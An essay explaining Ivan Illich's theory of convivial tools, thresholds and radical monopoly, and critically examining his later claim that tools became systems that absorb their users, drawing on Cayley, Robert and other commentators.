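# Ivan Illich's Claim That the Age of Tools Gave Way to an Age of Systems

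## What did Illich first mean by a tool, and how did he hope to limit tools?

Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was a Catholic priest, historian and social critic who became famous in the 1970s for arguing that modern societies had to limit their machines and institutions. He entered the priesthood in 1950 and worked among Puerto Rican migrants in New York, then in Puerto Rico. From 1961 he ran an institute he had founded in Cuernavaca, Mexico, which became the Center for Intercultural Documentation (CIDOC). The Vatican summoned him in 1968 over his attacks on American missionary work in Latin America, which he thought mostly exported institutions that did not function. The next year Rome put a ban on CIDOC, and Illich withdrew from Church service, though he never renounced the priesthood. Between 1970 and 1975 he published a series of polemical books against schools, transport and medicine. The Canadian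 broadcaster David Cayley, who tells this story in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* (2021), recorded long conversations with him in 1988, 1997 and 1999. By then Illich believed that the theory in those books no longer fitted the world.

### Tools, thresholds and radical monopoly

Illich (1973) gave the theory its general form in *Tools for Conviviality*. He used "tool" to mean "all rationally designed devices, be they artifacts or rules, codes or operators", which includes hammers, lathes and power stations, but also school systems, marriage laws and the arrangements that produce what a society calls "health" or "knowledge". He left out only things, such as basic food, that a given culture does not treat as open to rational planning. Most writers of the time would have said "technology". Cayley, in *Illich as Revolutionary*, suggests that Illich avoided that word because it sounds like a single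 overwhelming fate, whereas people can at least imagine retooling.

Illich claimed that the big institutions of industrial society had each passed two turning points. He called them watersheds, though in writing about traffic he used the clearer word "threshold". A tool passes the first threshold when it demonstrably starts to do what people want of it, and the second when it has grown so large or powerful that it begins to defeat its own purpose.

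Medicine was his main example. Around 1913, Illich wrote, a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. By the mid-1950s medicine was producing new illness, such as drug-resistant microbes, genetic damage from prenatal X-rays, and months of extra life on a machine. He described this second threshold in terms of marginal returns. Medicine approached it when each further step of professionalization brought less physical benefit to the largest number of people, and passed it when further steps added to their suffering.

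Illich's dates are rough, and he did not insist on them. Cayley points out that women began to give birth in hospital around the time of the first threshold, when hospitals were demonstrably more dangerous than home. The second date is harder to defend, because people in rich countries kept living longer after 1955. Illich also conceded that no quantitative standard exists for adding up the harms he had in mind, which included loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering. The medical threshold therefore depends on a judgement about what medicine is for, and someone who mainly wants more years of life could reasonably place it much later or deny that it exists.

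A tool that passes the second threshold tends to acquire what Illich called a radical monopoly. An ordinary monopoly limits the choice of brand. If Coca-Cola drives out every other soft drink, a thirsty person can still have water or beer. A monopoly becomes radical when one type of product pushes out the things people used to do for themselves. Illich thought cars, whatever their brand, had done this in Los Angeles, where the layout of the city had practically ruled out walking and cycling. He thought undertakers were doing it in Mexico. A generation earlier, families had buried their own dead and needed only a gravedigger and a priest. Then funeral homes gained control of the new cemeteries, began to sell package deals, and found legislators willing to make their services compulsory.

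Illich's best evidence of this kind may be about housing. By his figures, 32 per cent of the one-family homes in Massachusetts in 1945 had been built by their owners, either with their own hands or under their full responsibility. By 1970 the share had fallen to 11 per cent, although tools and materials had made it easier to build one's own house, so technical difficulty cannot explain the fall. Illich blamed building codes, unions, mortgage rules and markets, all of which count as tools in his sense.

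Radical monopoly was one of six dangers Illich listed. The others were damage to the natural environment, a decline in what people learn without being taught, the concentration of power, a pace of change that cuts people off from precedent, and the frustration of using something that no longer serves its purpose. He treated them separately because solving one may not solve the others. For example, clean electricity, shared equally, would end the pollution but could still leave people unable to do anything without a motor.

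He contrasted all this with the convivial tool, which can be "easily used, by anybody, as often or as seldom as desired", for a purpose the user has chosen. A convivial tool requires no certificate, and its existence obliges nobody to use it. Industrial tools, he argued, let their designers decide what other people will want and expect. The distinction has little to do with how advanced a device is. Illich counted the telephone as convivial, because anyone with a coin could ring anyone and say anything, along with the public library, the alphabet and the Mexican village market. He did not want to abolish all other tools. He accepted that trains have to run on tracks, and thought a convivial society could keep some large factories and even television, so long as the balance favoured tools that left people free to act.

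The telephone is a difficult case, though, because owning one stops being optional once everyone has one and employers and friends expect an answer. Cayley, writing half a century later, lists the portable phone among the devices that dictate how people live. Illich's theory allows for this, since he held that a convivial institution becomes manipulative as it nears its second threshold. But it means that judging whether a tool is convivial requires looking at how much of life already depends on it as well as at the tool itself.

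### The real speed of a car

Illich thought he could put a number on the threshold in the case of traffic. In *Energy and Equity*, an essay that first ran in the French daily *Le Monde*, Illich (1973) counted every hour that a typical American man gave to his car. These included the hours he spent driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. The total was more than 1,600 hours a year for 7,500 miles of travel, or about 4.7 miles an hour, which is slightly faster than a brisk walk.

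The figures are consistent. Sixteen hundred hours a year is a little over four hours a day, or 27 per cent of a sixteen-hour waking day, and Illich put the share of its time that such a society spends on traffic at 28 per cent. Where people had no transport industry and walked, he put it at 3 to 8 per cent. He claimed that walkers and drivers get about the same distance for each hour they put in, but that drivers have to put in many more hours. If the percentages refer to the same waking day, walkers spend between 175 and 470 hours a year, enough for perhaps 600 to 1,600 miles, compared with the driver's 7,500.

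Illich gave no breakdown of the 1,600 hours, so the figure is hard to check. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 7,500 miles takes 300 hours to drive. That leaves 1,300 hours for parking and, mostly, for earning the money, which is about two thirds of a full-time working year. Few people can have spent two thirds of their pay on a car, so the figure is probably too high. But Illich's conclusion holds even after a large correction. If the 1,300 hours are halved, the real speed rises to about 8 miles an hour, and if they are cut to a quarter, it rises to 12, which is still a cyclist's pace. The real speed also depends on the wage. Someone on four times the pay earns the price of the same car in a quarter of the time, so well-paid people do travel faster, and this inequality was a large part of what Illich objected to.

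Illich used the bicycle as his standard of comparison. By his figures, a person on foot uses 0.75 calories to carry each gram of body weight a kilometre, while a cyclist uses 0.15 and goes three or four times as fast. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is roughly 50 kilocalories a kilometre on foot and 10 on a bicycle. Bicycles also take up little room. Moving 40,000 people across a bridge in an hour takes twelve lanes by car, four by bus, and two by bicycle.

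More importantly, a cyclist saves time without taking it from anyone else. Fast vehicles need wide roads, which push homes, shops and clinics further apart, and soon everyone has to travel further, including people without cars. Beyond a critical speed, Illich wrote, "no one can save time without forcing another to lose it". He put that speed at about 15 miles an hour, but he admitted that he was working from limited information, and elsewhere in the same essay he was content with a transport system that ran at up to 25. He had no objection to using motors below that limit to carry the sick, the lame, the old "and the just plain lazy".

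### A ceiling that citizens set

A speed limit of this kind is the model for Illich's politics. It caps one technical property of a tool, leaves people to decide how to use it, and applies equally to a private car and a state-owned bus. Illich wanted people to decide on "the roof of technological characteristics under which a society wants to live", a phrase quoted in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*. The philosopher Carl Mitcham (1991), in an essay also called *Tools for Conviviality*, reads the 1973 book as a sustained argument against the view that technology is neutral and that its effects depend only on who uses it and why. On Illich's account, a motorway network or a strip mine does its damage whoever owns it, so socialists were wrong to fight over ownership, and politics should mainly settle what kinds of tools a society will allow.

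Illich divided the work of limiting tools into three steps. People first have to accept in principle that a limit is needed. Research can then find the range in which the threshold lies, for instance the speeds at which motor traffic starts to crowd out walking. Finally, each community decides how much inequality and hurry it will put up with in exchange for more power. Illich deliberately kept experts out of this last step because, as he argued in *Tools for Conviviality*, they can measure what a body endures, but only the people concerned can say what they will tolerate. He also feared that planners would set every limit just short of catastrophe and keep industry running at the highest level anyone could survive. He wanted citizens to set lower limits through a series of temporary agreements, using votes, courts and ordinary argument.

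Schools show how a limit would work for a tool that has no speed. Despite the title of his 1971 book *Deschooling Society*, Illich wrote that a convivial society "does not exclude all schools"; it excludes a compulsory system that denies privileges to those who drop out. He compared compulsory schooling to forced attendance at a religious ritual, and he wanted the law to disestablish the school, much as some states had disestablished their churches. The limit here applies to the legal power to compel attendance. Without that power, a school becomes something like a library, open to those who find it useful.

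Illich explained the harm in compulsion by comparing schools with shoes. Many people in Latin America had always gone barefoot or worn sandals, and this had not excluded them from anything. Once some countries began to bar barefoot people from schools, jobs and public services, everybody needed shoes. Schools too had always been scarce, he argued, but they became an obstacle to learning only when laws made them free and compulsory.

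The comparison exposes a weakness in the remedy that Illich recognized. He wrote that the school's monopoly depended less on truancy laws than on employers who turned away the unschooled and on the practice of reserving public money for certified teachers. If the attendance law were repealed, most parents would keep sending their children to school, because a child without a certificate would still find few jobs. He could imagine a majority against the school system, made up of childless taxpayers, religious parents who wanted their own schools, and people who objected to compulsion itself. But he thought that in ordinary times such a majority would trim the schools, which would make what remained look more legitimate. He also worried that educators working outside schools might condition people more effectively than schools ever had.

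All of these proposals depend on how people see their tools. To limit traffic, people have to be able to look at it from outside, as something they took up for their own purposes and could give up. Cayley writes that only citizens who believe they have the right, the capacity and the power to choose can form the community Illich had in mind. Illich knew that many people were far from this. Most of those voting on the speed limit would be passengers, and he wrote that the "habitual passenger" has "lost the power to conceive of himself outside the passenger role" and responds to every traffic jam by demanding more transport.

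He had two answers in 1973. The first was that people could still state their own purposes in ordinary language and through legal procedure, which industry had misused but not completely corrupted. This fits poorly with his complaint, in the same book, that people who once said "I want to walk" now say "I need transportation". The second was a crisis. Illich thought it "highly improbable" that people would accept limits without a catastrophe, and he expected one soon. He predicted that the major institutions would then lose their authority almost overnight, as the Roman Church had in the Reformation, but the crisis did not come.

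Illich also wrote in *Tools for Conviviality* that nobody can really own "a tool that cannot be controlled", such as a motorway network or a compulsory school system. He warned that if society failed to set limits on tools, man would end up "a prisoner in the shell of technology". In 1973, he still thought there was time to choose otherwise.

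## What did Illich say had changed, and how does a system differ from a tool?

The politics of limits depended on people who could look at a school or a motorway from outside and ask whether it still served them. Illich came to think he had taken such people for granted. In the late 1990s he said that in the 1970s he had still been imagining "someone who stood in front of large institutions" and believed he could use them for his own dreams or needs. Cayley reports this remark in his 2021 essay *Gaia and the Path of the Earth*, and says that by the time Illich made it, he thought people had been "swallowed by the system". Illich never wrote a book about this, so readers have to piece the claim together from talks and conversations of the late 1980s and the 1990s, and it changed over that time. Even Cayley, a friend who mostly agreed with him, calls the result partial and "occasionally caricatured".

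### Sugar requirements

Cayley reread all of Illich's books before interviewing him in September 1988, but found that Illich had little interest in going over them. The week's recordings became the CBC radio series *Part Moon Part Travelling Salesman* (1989) and the book *Ivan Illich in Conversation* (1992). In the interviews, Illich said that "a change of the mental space in which we live" had happened for very many people during the mid-1980s, as one way of seeing things broke down and another emerged. He mentioned the writer Morris Berman's term for the new condition, a "cybernetic dream state", and said he had not expected to see such a change in his lifetime. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s alongside the first electronic computers, is the study of how machines, animals and organizations regulate themselves through feedback.

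Illich's example was a student who had visited him the week before. They drank a glass of cider, and he offered her a second. She declined because her "sugar requirements" were already met and she did not want to get into a sugar high. Cayley adds that his wife had overheard a mother at lunch telling her child that it was enough protein and time for some carbohydrates.

Illich and Cayley were struck by the student's reason for refusing a second glass. She compared a quantity with a level it ought not to exceed, roughly as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room, rather than saying she had had enough to drink or treating the offer as hospitality. The story explains what Illich meant, but it is weak evidence for a new epoch. Dieters counted calories long before anyone had a computer at home, and the student's worry about a sugar high suggests that she was also thinking of how too much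 sugar feels. Nor can the story show how many people had changed in this way, or when.

Illich had slightly better evidence from a seminar at the University of Freiburg. He told the audience there about a meeting of social scientists in Chicago around 1968, where a young Marxist had complained to him, "I don't get your message." Illich thought the man was insulting him by likening him to a radio station, and replied that he did not intend to be a transmitter. The Freiburg audience was 15 to 20 men of about his own age and 20 or 30 students, with nobody between them in age. None of the students understood why he had been offended, since they took it for granted that people transmit information to each other. About a quarter of the older men remembered being struck when somebody first compared them to a computer or a system.

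A quarter of that group is four or five people, and they were responding to a well-known man who had just told them his own version of the memory. The students' puzzlement is more interesting, because one would expect it if a metaphor had become so ordinary that nobody recognized it as one. But the Chicago incident puts the start of the change in the late 1960s, well before the date Illich gave.

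### The self as a text

Illich thought computers change how people see themselves, even people who never use one. He explained this through the history of reading, which he had studied for *ABC: The Alphabetization of the Popular Mind*, a book he wrote with the literary scholar Barry Sanders.

Until the early twelfth century, European monks mostly read aloud, sounding out words from unbroken lines of letters. Over the next couple of generations, scribes everywhere began to separate words and add paragraphs, titles, tables of contents and alphabetical indexes. Readers could now follow a page silently and look things up in it, and authors could use the page to set out the order of their thoughts. Illich said that the page had become a mirror of the mind, and that people began to imagine the self as a text too. Examining one's conscience became a kind of reading. Sculptors carved the Last Judgement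 over church doors, with a judge consulting an account book. A document that a person could hold replaced the sworn oath.

Illich said all this happened without any increase in the share of people who could write. A peasant who couldn't read still walked under the carved judge on his way into church, and he knew the abbey kept a written record of debts. Illich called this outlook "lay literacy". He thought the computer was having the same sort of effect on people, whether or not they could use one.

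He was less careful about the computer itself. He called the word processor a "text composer" and said it was eating up the page as a mirror of the soul. He claimed he could recognize any book written on one. The first was Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which an admirer gave him in Berlin in 1981. Illich couldn't get into it. To him, the paragraphs did not seem to come from an inner flow. It was as if someone had tried to reorganize a river by moving pieces of it around. Then he read the introduction, in which Hofstadter thanked his computer. Illich vowed never to type a sequence of sentences into a computer without first writing it out with a felt-tip pen.

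One correct guess, made just after he had first heard of text composers, is not evidence of a general ability. Cayley rightly says in the broadcast that if Illich were wrong about this, his argument would still hold. Illich was mainly concerned about students who asked him what data he had, what program he was following and what he wanted to communicate. He drew a parallel with the twelfth century, for which he could cite page layouts, sculpture, legal practice and habits of prayer. His evidence for the 1980s is much weaker, since it consists of a handful of remarks, nearly all from people in universities.

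### From tool to system

In 1988 Illich still discussed these matters in terms of tools. He hoped people would focus on "what tools do to our perception" rather than on how they could use tools. In the same broadcast his friend John McKnight, of Northwestern University, called the computer "the ultimately unconvivial tool".

By November 1993, when he went to Bordeaux to honour Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technology, Illich had moved partway to a different view. Ellul's work had helped him identify the thresholds he wrote about in the 1970s. *Postscript Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence Three Decades Later* (2022) quotes his new description of such a threshold as the point at which education, transport or medicine begins to "absorb, conceptually and physically, the client into the tool". The user now disappears into the device, but only after a project has passed a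 threshold, and the device is still a tool.

In March 1996 Illich told the American Catholic Philosophical Association, meeting in Los Angeles, that the tool was disappearing. In *Philosophy... Artifacts... Friendship*, the text of that talk, he says that an object which becomes a system "loses the otherness that is decisive for the character of tool". By otherness he meant that the object is separate from the person using it, as in the German word for "object", *Gegenstand*, literally a thing that stands opposite. When he was born, in 1926, people took an object to be real and external to themselves, and they took technology to be something they used for an end of their own. Architects then drew on paper and modelled in clay. By 1996 they worked on a screen, and software came with "context-sensitive help". A reader has to interpret a book, whereas help of this kind responds to whatever the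 user is doing. Illich also blamed television and schooling, which he said turn the eyes into "system components" over many years.

In 1988 Illich had spoken of a change in people's minds. In his 1996 talk he said that objects had changed too: "things have mutated from being instruments to becoming systems". He raised this with Catholic philosophers for a religious reason. The saints had left rules for resisting money, vanity and the flesh, but he thought nobody had yet worked out how to resist objects that had become systems.

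### The hammer and the dog

Illich explained the distinction most clearly in the recordings of 1997 and 1999, which Cayley used for a second radio series, Ideas' *The Corruption of Christianity* (2000), and for the posthumous book *The Rivers North of the Future* (2005). In the last programme of the series, Illich says that a hammer can be seen as "something made for hammering", whether a craftsman, a little girl or a mill takes hold of it. A sword is for killing, whether it is touched by a noble born to the sword or a peasant who has trained with one. The purpose has passed from the hand into the object, so the object can lie on a bench, belonging to nobody in particular, until someone decides to pick it up.

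Illich called this gap between the person and the instrument "distality", an anatomical term that Cayley thought ill-chosen. In the broadcast, Cayley explains it by saying that a tool can take on whatever intention the user has. The examples don't quite suggest this, because a sword doesn't suit every intention. But the user does keep the freedom to use the tool or leave it alone.

The gap closes, Illich went on, when people conceive of the man and the hammer as a system, or of "the dog and the man who holds the leash". He did not spell out the second example, but it can be described in both ways. On the older view, the man is a user, the leash is his instrument, and his purpose is to control the dog. Someone trained in cybernetics would describe the same walk as a loop. The dog pulls, the man leans back, the dog slows down, the man lets the leash go slack, and the dog pulls again. Each movement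 is both a cause and an effect of the others. Cayley, in his 2021 essay, makes the same point about a thermostat: the temperature regulates the furnace, the furnace regulates the temperature, and neither is the cause. The man with the leash still acts, but in Illich's words, "the operator is part of the system within which he operates and regulates".

He meant "system" only in this sense, not in the sense that covers Hegel's philosophy or a way of making coffee. Cayley sums up the contrast: "One uses a hammer but joins a network." A person who joins a network becomes part of it, and other people's use of it then partly depends on him. This is why, as Illich says in a remark quoted in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, the computer "cannot be conceptualized as a tool" in the sense of the last 800 years.

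But hammers and dogs have not changed. In this passage the gap between man and hammer closes when people *conceive* of the two as a system, which sounds like a change in description, whereas in 1996 Illich had said that the things themselves had mutated. He never resolved the difference. The most sensible reading is probably that he believed both that some new devices include their users and that people who live with such devices learn to describe everything else, even their own bodies, in the same terms.

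Illich worried most about the body. Jean Robert, a friend of Illich who wrote a book on his late thought, writes in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking* (2023) that people who let others define them as immune systems end up as sub-systems of a worldwide biomedical system. A review of the 2005 book in the magazine Geist highlights the same idea, that people are learning "to inhabit immune systems rather than bodies".

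The late interviews also help explain why the cider mattered. Illich told Cayley that he avoided describing anyone as "in need", because someone other than him can satisfy a need, and a professional or an agency could most probably do so more efficiently. Similarly, any source of sugar will meet a sugar requirement, but a glass of cider from one's host has to come from the host.

### Hands, angels and instruments

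Illich thought that the distinction between user and tool began at some point in history and later ended. He said that Plato used the word *organon* for both the hand and the hammering hand. In the 1996 talk, Illich added that the word could mean the hand, the hammer, or the two as a unit. People had always used hammers, but on his account they had no general idea of a tool as something separate from the body.

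One word is weak evidence for this, since English speakers use "organ", which comes from *organon*, for both a kidney and a church instrument and have no trouble telling them apart. Illich's case is stronger for the Middle Ages, where he could point to writers who said something new. Robert names two. Around 1128 the monk Theophilus Presbyter wrote a treatise on the crafts that treated tools as separable from the craftsman's hands. Hugh of St Victor, who taught in Paris at about the same time, derived the word "mechanical" from the Greek for an adulterer. Robert guesses that Hugh sensed something improper in a tool that anybody could use.

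In the following century philosophers gave the separated tool a place in their theory of causes. Aristotle had distinguished four causes. A table has a material cause (the wood), a formal cause (its shape), an efficient cause (the carpenter) and a final cause (what it is for). Robert says that the scholastics added a fifth, the instrumental cause, which here would be the saw that does the cutting but carries out the carpenter's intention. Illich dated the new concept to about 1240.

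For a long time Illich believed that the idea of the instrument came from the theology of the sacraments. A priest baptizes with water, but on the Catholic view God acts, and the rite is God's instrument. This origin fit Illich's view that the worst features of the modern world were corruptions of Christian gifts. If theologians had invented the instrument to explain grace, modern technology was one more example. In Los Angeles he said, "I was wrong," and traced the idea instead to scholastic thinking about angels. The scholastics thought it unfitting for God to act on the world directly. They held that angels guided the heavenly bodies, which governed everything below the moon. Illich now thought that philosophers came to need a cause that works on another's behalf in order to explain this arrangement. He stressed that angels can fail, unlike the sacraments, which work infallibly.

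The correction removes a piece of evidence for Illich's view of Christianity, but it barely weakens his claim about systems, which requires only that the idea of a separate tool arose in the Middle Ages. Cayley still links tools with the sacraments in his 2021 essay, where he writes that twelfth-century theologians conceived of even the seven sacraments as instruments. He does not mention the angels at that point. The two accounts are compatible if the sacraments were an early application of the idea rather than its source.

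Cybernetics then joined user and device together again. Illich knew the field through his friend Heinz von Foerster, who had been secretary of the conferences where its founders met and who visited CIDOC. Illich vehemently disagreed with the many people who welcomed systems thinking as a recovery of an older, more organic view of human beings, like that of the Greeks. In the Greek view, the hammer extends a living arm, and its user can feel what he is doing. A system is an abstraction that nobody can see or touch, in which the arm and the hammer are components of equal status.

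Illich's dates for the start of the new age vary. In 1988 he spoke of the mid-1980s, and in the late 1990s he said that the age of tools "comes to an end with the 80s". Cayley puts the change in the early 1980s and says the new age's premises were by then well enough established to seem obvious to Illich. Robert says the age of tools declined between 1970 and 1980, as words like "input" and "output" spread into ordinary speech. The length given for the age of tools also varies, from 600 years in the 1996 talk to 800 elsewhere. Robert offers a way to reconcile these figures by dating the concept of the tool to the twelfth century and the technology built on it to the fourteenth.

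A spread of ten or fifteen years matters little at the end of an age that lasted for centuries, and the medieval change also took a couple of generations. Cayley allows for this, writing that ages overlap and that precursors of the new age can be found throughout the middle of the twentieth century. His view is reasonable, but it fits badly with the "catastrophic breakdown" Illich described in 1988. If the change was gradual, many people in the 1980s must still have stood apart from their institutions as they had in the age of tools, and some presumably still do.

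## Why would limits become harder to set, and does the argument hold?

Cayley reconstructed Illich's late argument about limits from his admission that he had pictured someone standing in front of institutions. It runs roughly like this:

1. To limit a device, people have to judge that beyond some point it no longer serves them.
2. They can judge this only by purposes that they hold independently of the device.
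3. To hold such purposes, they have to see the device as separate from themselves, as something they can take up or leave.
4. A system counts its users among its parts, and they take their purposes from it.
5. People who live inside systems therefore lose the standpoint from which they could set a limit.

Medicine shows how limits might become harder to set. Illich opened *Medical Nemesis* (1975) by declaring that the medical establishment had become a major threat to health. Ten years later, Cayley reports, he thought the words in that sentence no longer fit. As he saw it, doctors had become "adjuncts" who administered treatments according to protocols, and "health" had come to cover so much that pursuing it was itself a threat to health in the older sense. Patients had learned to think of themselves in terms of risk. Illich called this disembodying, because a person who thinks about her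 risk places herself in a population for which future events can be calculated.

A commuter in 1973 could compare the hours he gave to his car with the distance he covered. Someone who takes a pill to lower a risk usually feels no different whether it works or not, and learns from the clinic that her number has improved. She has to judge medicine by medicine's own measure. The historian Barbara Duden, who worked closely with Illich, saw the same change. *The Eclipse of Tools* (Ferraris, 2023) takes a passage from Robert's book in which Duden says that before 1980 medicine pictured a body in constant need of treatment, and that it now asks patients to make decisions. The patient did not come up with the options or the probabilities she uses to choose among them, so she has less freedom than it seems.

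The weak point is the fourth step, which joins the claim that a system includes its users to the claim that it supplies all their purposes. The first can be true without the second. A choir includes its singers, yet they often complain about the conductor. Even a thermostat, the standard example of a cybernetic loop, needs somebody to set it. Cayley notes that the British scientist James Lovelock, who thought of the whole earth as a self-regulating system, accepted this.

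Illich needed a stronger premise, and Cayley finds one in the last part of his essay, which is that systems have no outside, so all thought or action in relation to a system becomes part of it. If this is true of the systems people live in, nobody can judge them from an independent position. But that is a lot to assume, and it may not be enough to support the argument. People can sometimes change a system from within, as when a singer's complaint gets a choir's conductor replaced.

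### Description or device?

Almost anything can be described as a system, as the man with the dog shows. If the age of systems is just a fashion for such descriptions, people can go back to the old ones whenever they like, and nobody has lost a standpoint.

Illich answered that perception had changed along with vocabulary. Robert traces this idea to about 1980, when Illich met Duden in Berlin and took up the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that the social body determines how people perceive the physical one. Illich came to regret that he had until then analysed modern ideas only as concepts, which Robert likens to walking on one leg. This matters for limits because a habit of perception is harder to drop than a description, which people can replace when somebody offers a better one. For example, a fluent reader can't see only marks when she looks at a word in her own language.

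Two examples from the Brazilian writer Neto Leão show how much one concedes by giving this answer. In *Imagination lost*, Leão (2023) writes that he acts on what he feels when he takes melatonin after too many hours at a screen, but acts as "a sub-system within a system" when he takes Prozac because of a risk to his immune system. He swallows a pill in both cases, and the difference lies in how he understands his body. On this account, the change happened mainly in people. It still matters, but people pick up habits unevenly, and some can presumably unlearn them.

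There is also some reason to think the devices themselves changed. Ferraris, following Robert, contrasts an axe or a pencil with a computer system, which he says nobody can put down because it is linked to a vast web. Taken literally this is false, since people switch their computers off every night. But someone who leaves a network still has to deal with the employers, banks and friends who stayed in it, a problem that putting down a hammer doesn't create. This difference doesn't depend on whether people have heard of cybernetics.

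### How much of this was in the 1973 book?

A pedestrian in Los Angeles is in much the same position, which Illich had described in 1973 as the effect of a radical monopoly. This weakens the case for a new epoch. *Tools for Conviviality* also contained much else from the later claim, including uncontrollable tools, a warning about a prisoner in the shell of technology, and an operator who was part of his machine. Chen's reading notes, *Ivan Illich (1989) — Tools for Conviviality*, quote a passage about a jet pilot, a "mere operator" needed for lack of a better computer. Illich was already familiar with cybernetics, too. In his acknowledgements, he listed his friend Heinz von Foerster among the people who had most decisively influenced his ideas.

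Illich himself later made the distinction less clear. In his 1993 tribute to Ellul, quoted at length in Mitcham's *Postscript* (2023), Illich still placed the absorption of clients at the old thresholds, which suggests that the 1980s continued the same process.

Cayley gave the best reply in a 2024 interview that Ken Myers included in Mars Hill Audio's *Remembering David Cayley, 1946–2026* (2026). He said that however overgrown the school had become, people still thought of it as a tool: "It was to accomplish something." Illich's early charge that schools produced ignorance had force because everyone agreed that schools were for learning. But in the late interviews, Illich defined a system as an arrangement of feedback loops that seeks to survive by keeping an informational balance, a definition Leão quotes. A system in this sense has no purpose beyond its own survival, so critics can't accuse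 it of defeating its purpose, as Illich had accused schools.

Illich's own questions changed accordingly. *The Two Lives of Ivan Illich*, a review in La Vie des idées, observes that his early criticism dealt almost entirely with what objects do and barely touched on what they "say". Robert uses that phrase for what people come to believe about themselves by living with objects.

This reply shows that there are two kinds of criticism, but not that institutions moved from one to the other in the 1980s. Hospitals went on claiming to heal people, and anyone could still ask whether they did. The clearest change was in what Illich expected. He told Cayley that in *Tools for Conviviality* he had come as close as he could to stating principles for political action "around 1972", and that he did not expect to do better now. He had believed then in "a true flipping in consciousness", but he now feared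 that many of his reasons for believing in it had gone.

Leão offers a way to keep the late claim without the sudden break. He distinguishes three ways in which an oversized tool works against its users, which he calls technical, structural and symbolic. In the case of cars, the technical effect is that they get stuck in traffic, and the structural effect is that they push walkers off the road. The symbolic effect is that people who have sat in cars for long enough start to think of themselves as beings who need to be transported. Leão proposes a third turning point, after Illich's original two, at which the symbolic effect has gone so deep that people can no longer perceive it. At that point the tool has become a system, and people try to solve the problem of too much technology with more technology. His example is the electric car, which replaces the engine but leaves the distances and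 the traffic unchanged.

In this version, the age of systems arrives institution by institution and to different degrees, which fits the evidence better than a single date in the 1980s. It also means limits get harder to set as a tool becomes more entrenched, a claim Illich could have accepted in 1973.

### Fortier's complaint about evidence

The philosopher Martin Fortier admired the early Illich for what he saw as a nearly infallible way of exposing the irrationality of modern institutions, but thought Illich had later opened himself to too many irrational influences. He particularly objected to distality, Illich's word for the gap between user and tool, and expected that critics could refute the late hypotheses for lack of empirical evidence.

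Robert reports all this to answer it, and he was hardly neutral. According to *Space Agnosticism as a Challenge to Modernity* (2026), he joined Illich in Cuernavaca in 1972 and settled there for good. But he openly calls the hypotheses daring, says that many of Illich's readers and friends fall into an embarrassed silence when asked about them, and promises to separate what he thinks true from what critics might refute.

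Robert's defence is that Illich had two projects, which need different evidence. In the 1970s Illich used data on schools, transport and hospitals, often from studies by the professionals who ran them. In the 1980s he turned to the perceptions from which people form their concepts, which figures on hospital performance can't reveal. A historian has to look for them in old texts. In those texts, Robert says, Illich found tools, the concept of an instrumental cause, and the adverb *instrumentaliter* in Thomas Aquinas, but never the word "technology". Robert concludes that projecting the modern word onto the past makes the past illegible.

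That answer is fair for the Middle Ages, because other scholars can check the same texts to see whether twelfth- and thirteenth-century writers began to treat tools as separate from the hand. It is much weaker for the end of the age of tools, on which the argument about limits depends. Robert sums up Illich's history of the tool in eight points, and only the last two concern the late twentieth century. They state, without documentation, that artifacts lost the character of tools and stopped serving human intentions.

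It may be possible to find the evidence Fortier wanted. If Illich was right, people writing letters and diaries in the 1990s should describe bodies, illnesses and wishes differently from people writing in the 1950s, and people who use the newer language should find it harder to say what a device is for and when they would give it up.

Cayley sympathized with Illich far more than Fortier did, but he found Illich's account of the new age partial and "sometimes disgruntled", and he too disliked the word "distality". Anatomists, dentists and gardeners use the term for distance from a point of attachment, so the growing tip of a plant is its distal part. Cayley thought Illich meant difference. In the 2024 interview, Cayley said the word "never really flew" and suggested "transcendence" instead, meaning the capacity to get outside.

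Cayley's correction improves the argument, because a carpenter gripping a hammer is at no distance from it but still knows that it isn't part of her. But the correction also makes the alleged loss harder to observe, since two people may use the same device in the same way while only one of them keeps this sense of difference.

### Where was Illich standing?

If systems have no outside, it is hard to see how Illich could have described them. He would have been part of one too, with no more independent a view than the student who turned down his cider.

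Illich's answer was that he came from somewhere else. He told Cayley that it was good to be "very consciously a remainder of the past". Dougald Hine (2025) notes that in his 1996 talk to the Catholic philosophers, Illich called himself a "xenocryst", a crystal foreign to the rock in which it sits. According to Robert, most historians of technology search the past for whatever seems to anticipate the present, while Illich tried to immerse himself in the twelfth century as fully as anyone can and then looked at the present from there. He did not feel at home in either period, and said he lived in a "double ghetto". Ferraris thinks Illich's readers can learn to do something similar, because a history that presents the modern age as a break with the past lets them step back from their own assumptions.

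This answers the objection, but only by giving up the claim that there is no outside. If studying medieval texts can give a person distance from systems, Illich can claim only that few people have it. That may still be a serious problem for his politics, because a speed limit needs a majority and most voters have not studied those texts.

Cayley's own history suggests that there are other ways to learn to question the new way of thinking. In the last programme of the Ideas series, he recalls that much of his radio work in the 1980s had presented a far sunnier view of the coming age, and that he came round to Illich's view as their friendship grew. Whether or not he was right to change his mind, he did so from well inside that way of thinking, largely through conversation.

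Standing outside also doesn't guarantee that one sees clearly. When Cayley tried to discuss Lovelock's evidence for Gaia, his theory that living things regulate the atmosphere, Illich refused, telling him to "stop it with that appeal to science". Cayley thinks Illich took the role of the man of the past too far here. Lovelock had discovered something about how clouds form and how land animals get their iodine, and calling his theory disembodying doesn't show that it is false.

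Cayley came to prefer the French philosopher Bruno Latour's reading of Gaia as a muddle that constantly sorts itself out, with no frame, goal or direction. Gaia has plenty of feedback, but nobody can survey it or predict where it will go, so it can still surprise people in a way that Illich thought systems made impossible. Latour was writing about the earth rather than about hospitals or computer networks. But if he was right, feedback can bind things together without forming the closed whole that Illich's argument depends on, and people within such an arrangement may still disagree about it and change it.

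### Friendship and renunciation

In the 2000 broadcast, Illich advised listeners to ask what they could do, here and now, for the person in front of them, rather than try to "humanize the hospital or the school". He had noticed a new sense of impotence among the people he talked to, who no longer believed that planning and policy could reorganize the world. He saw this as a danger to democracy, as most observers would, but also as an opening for friendship.

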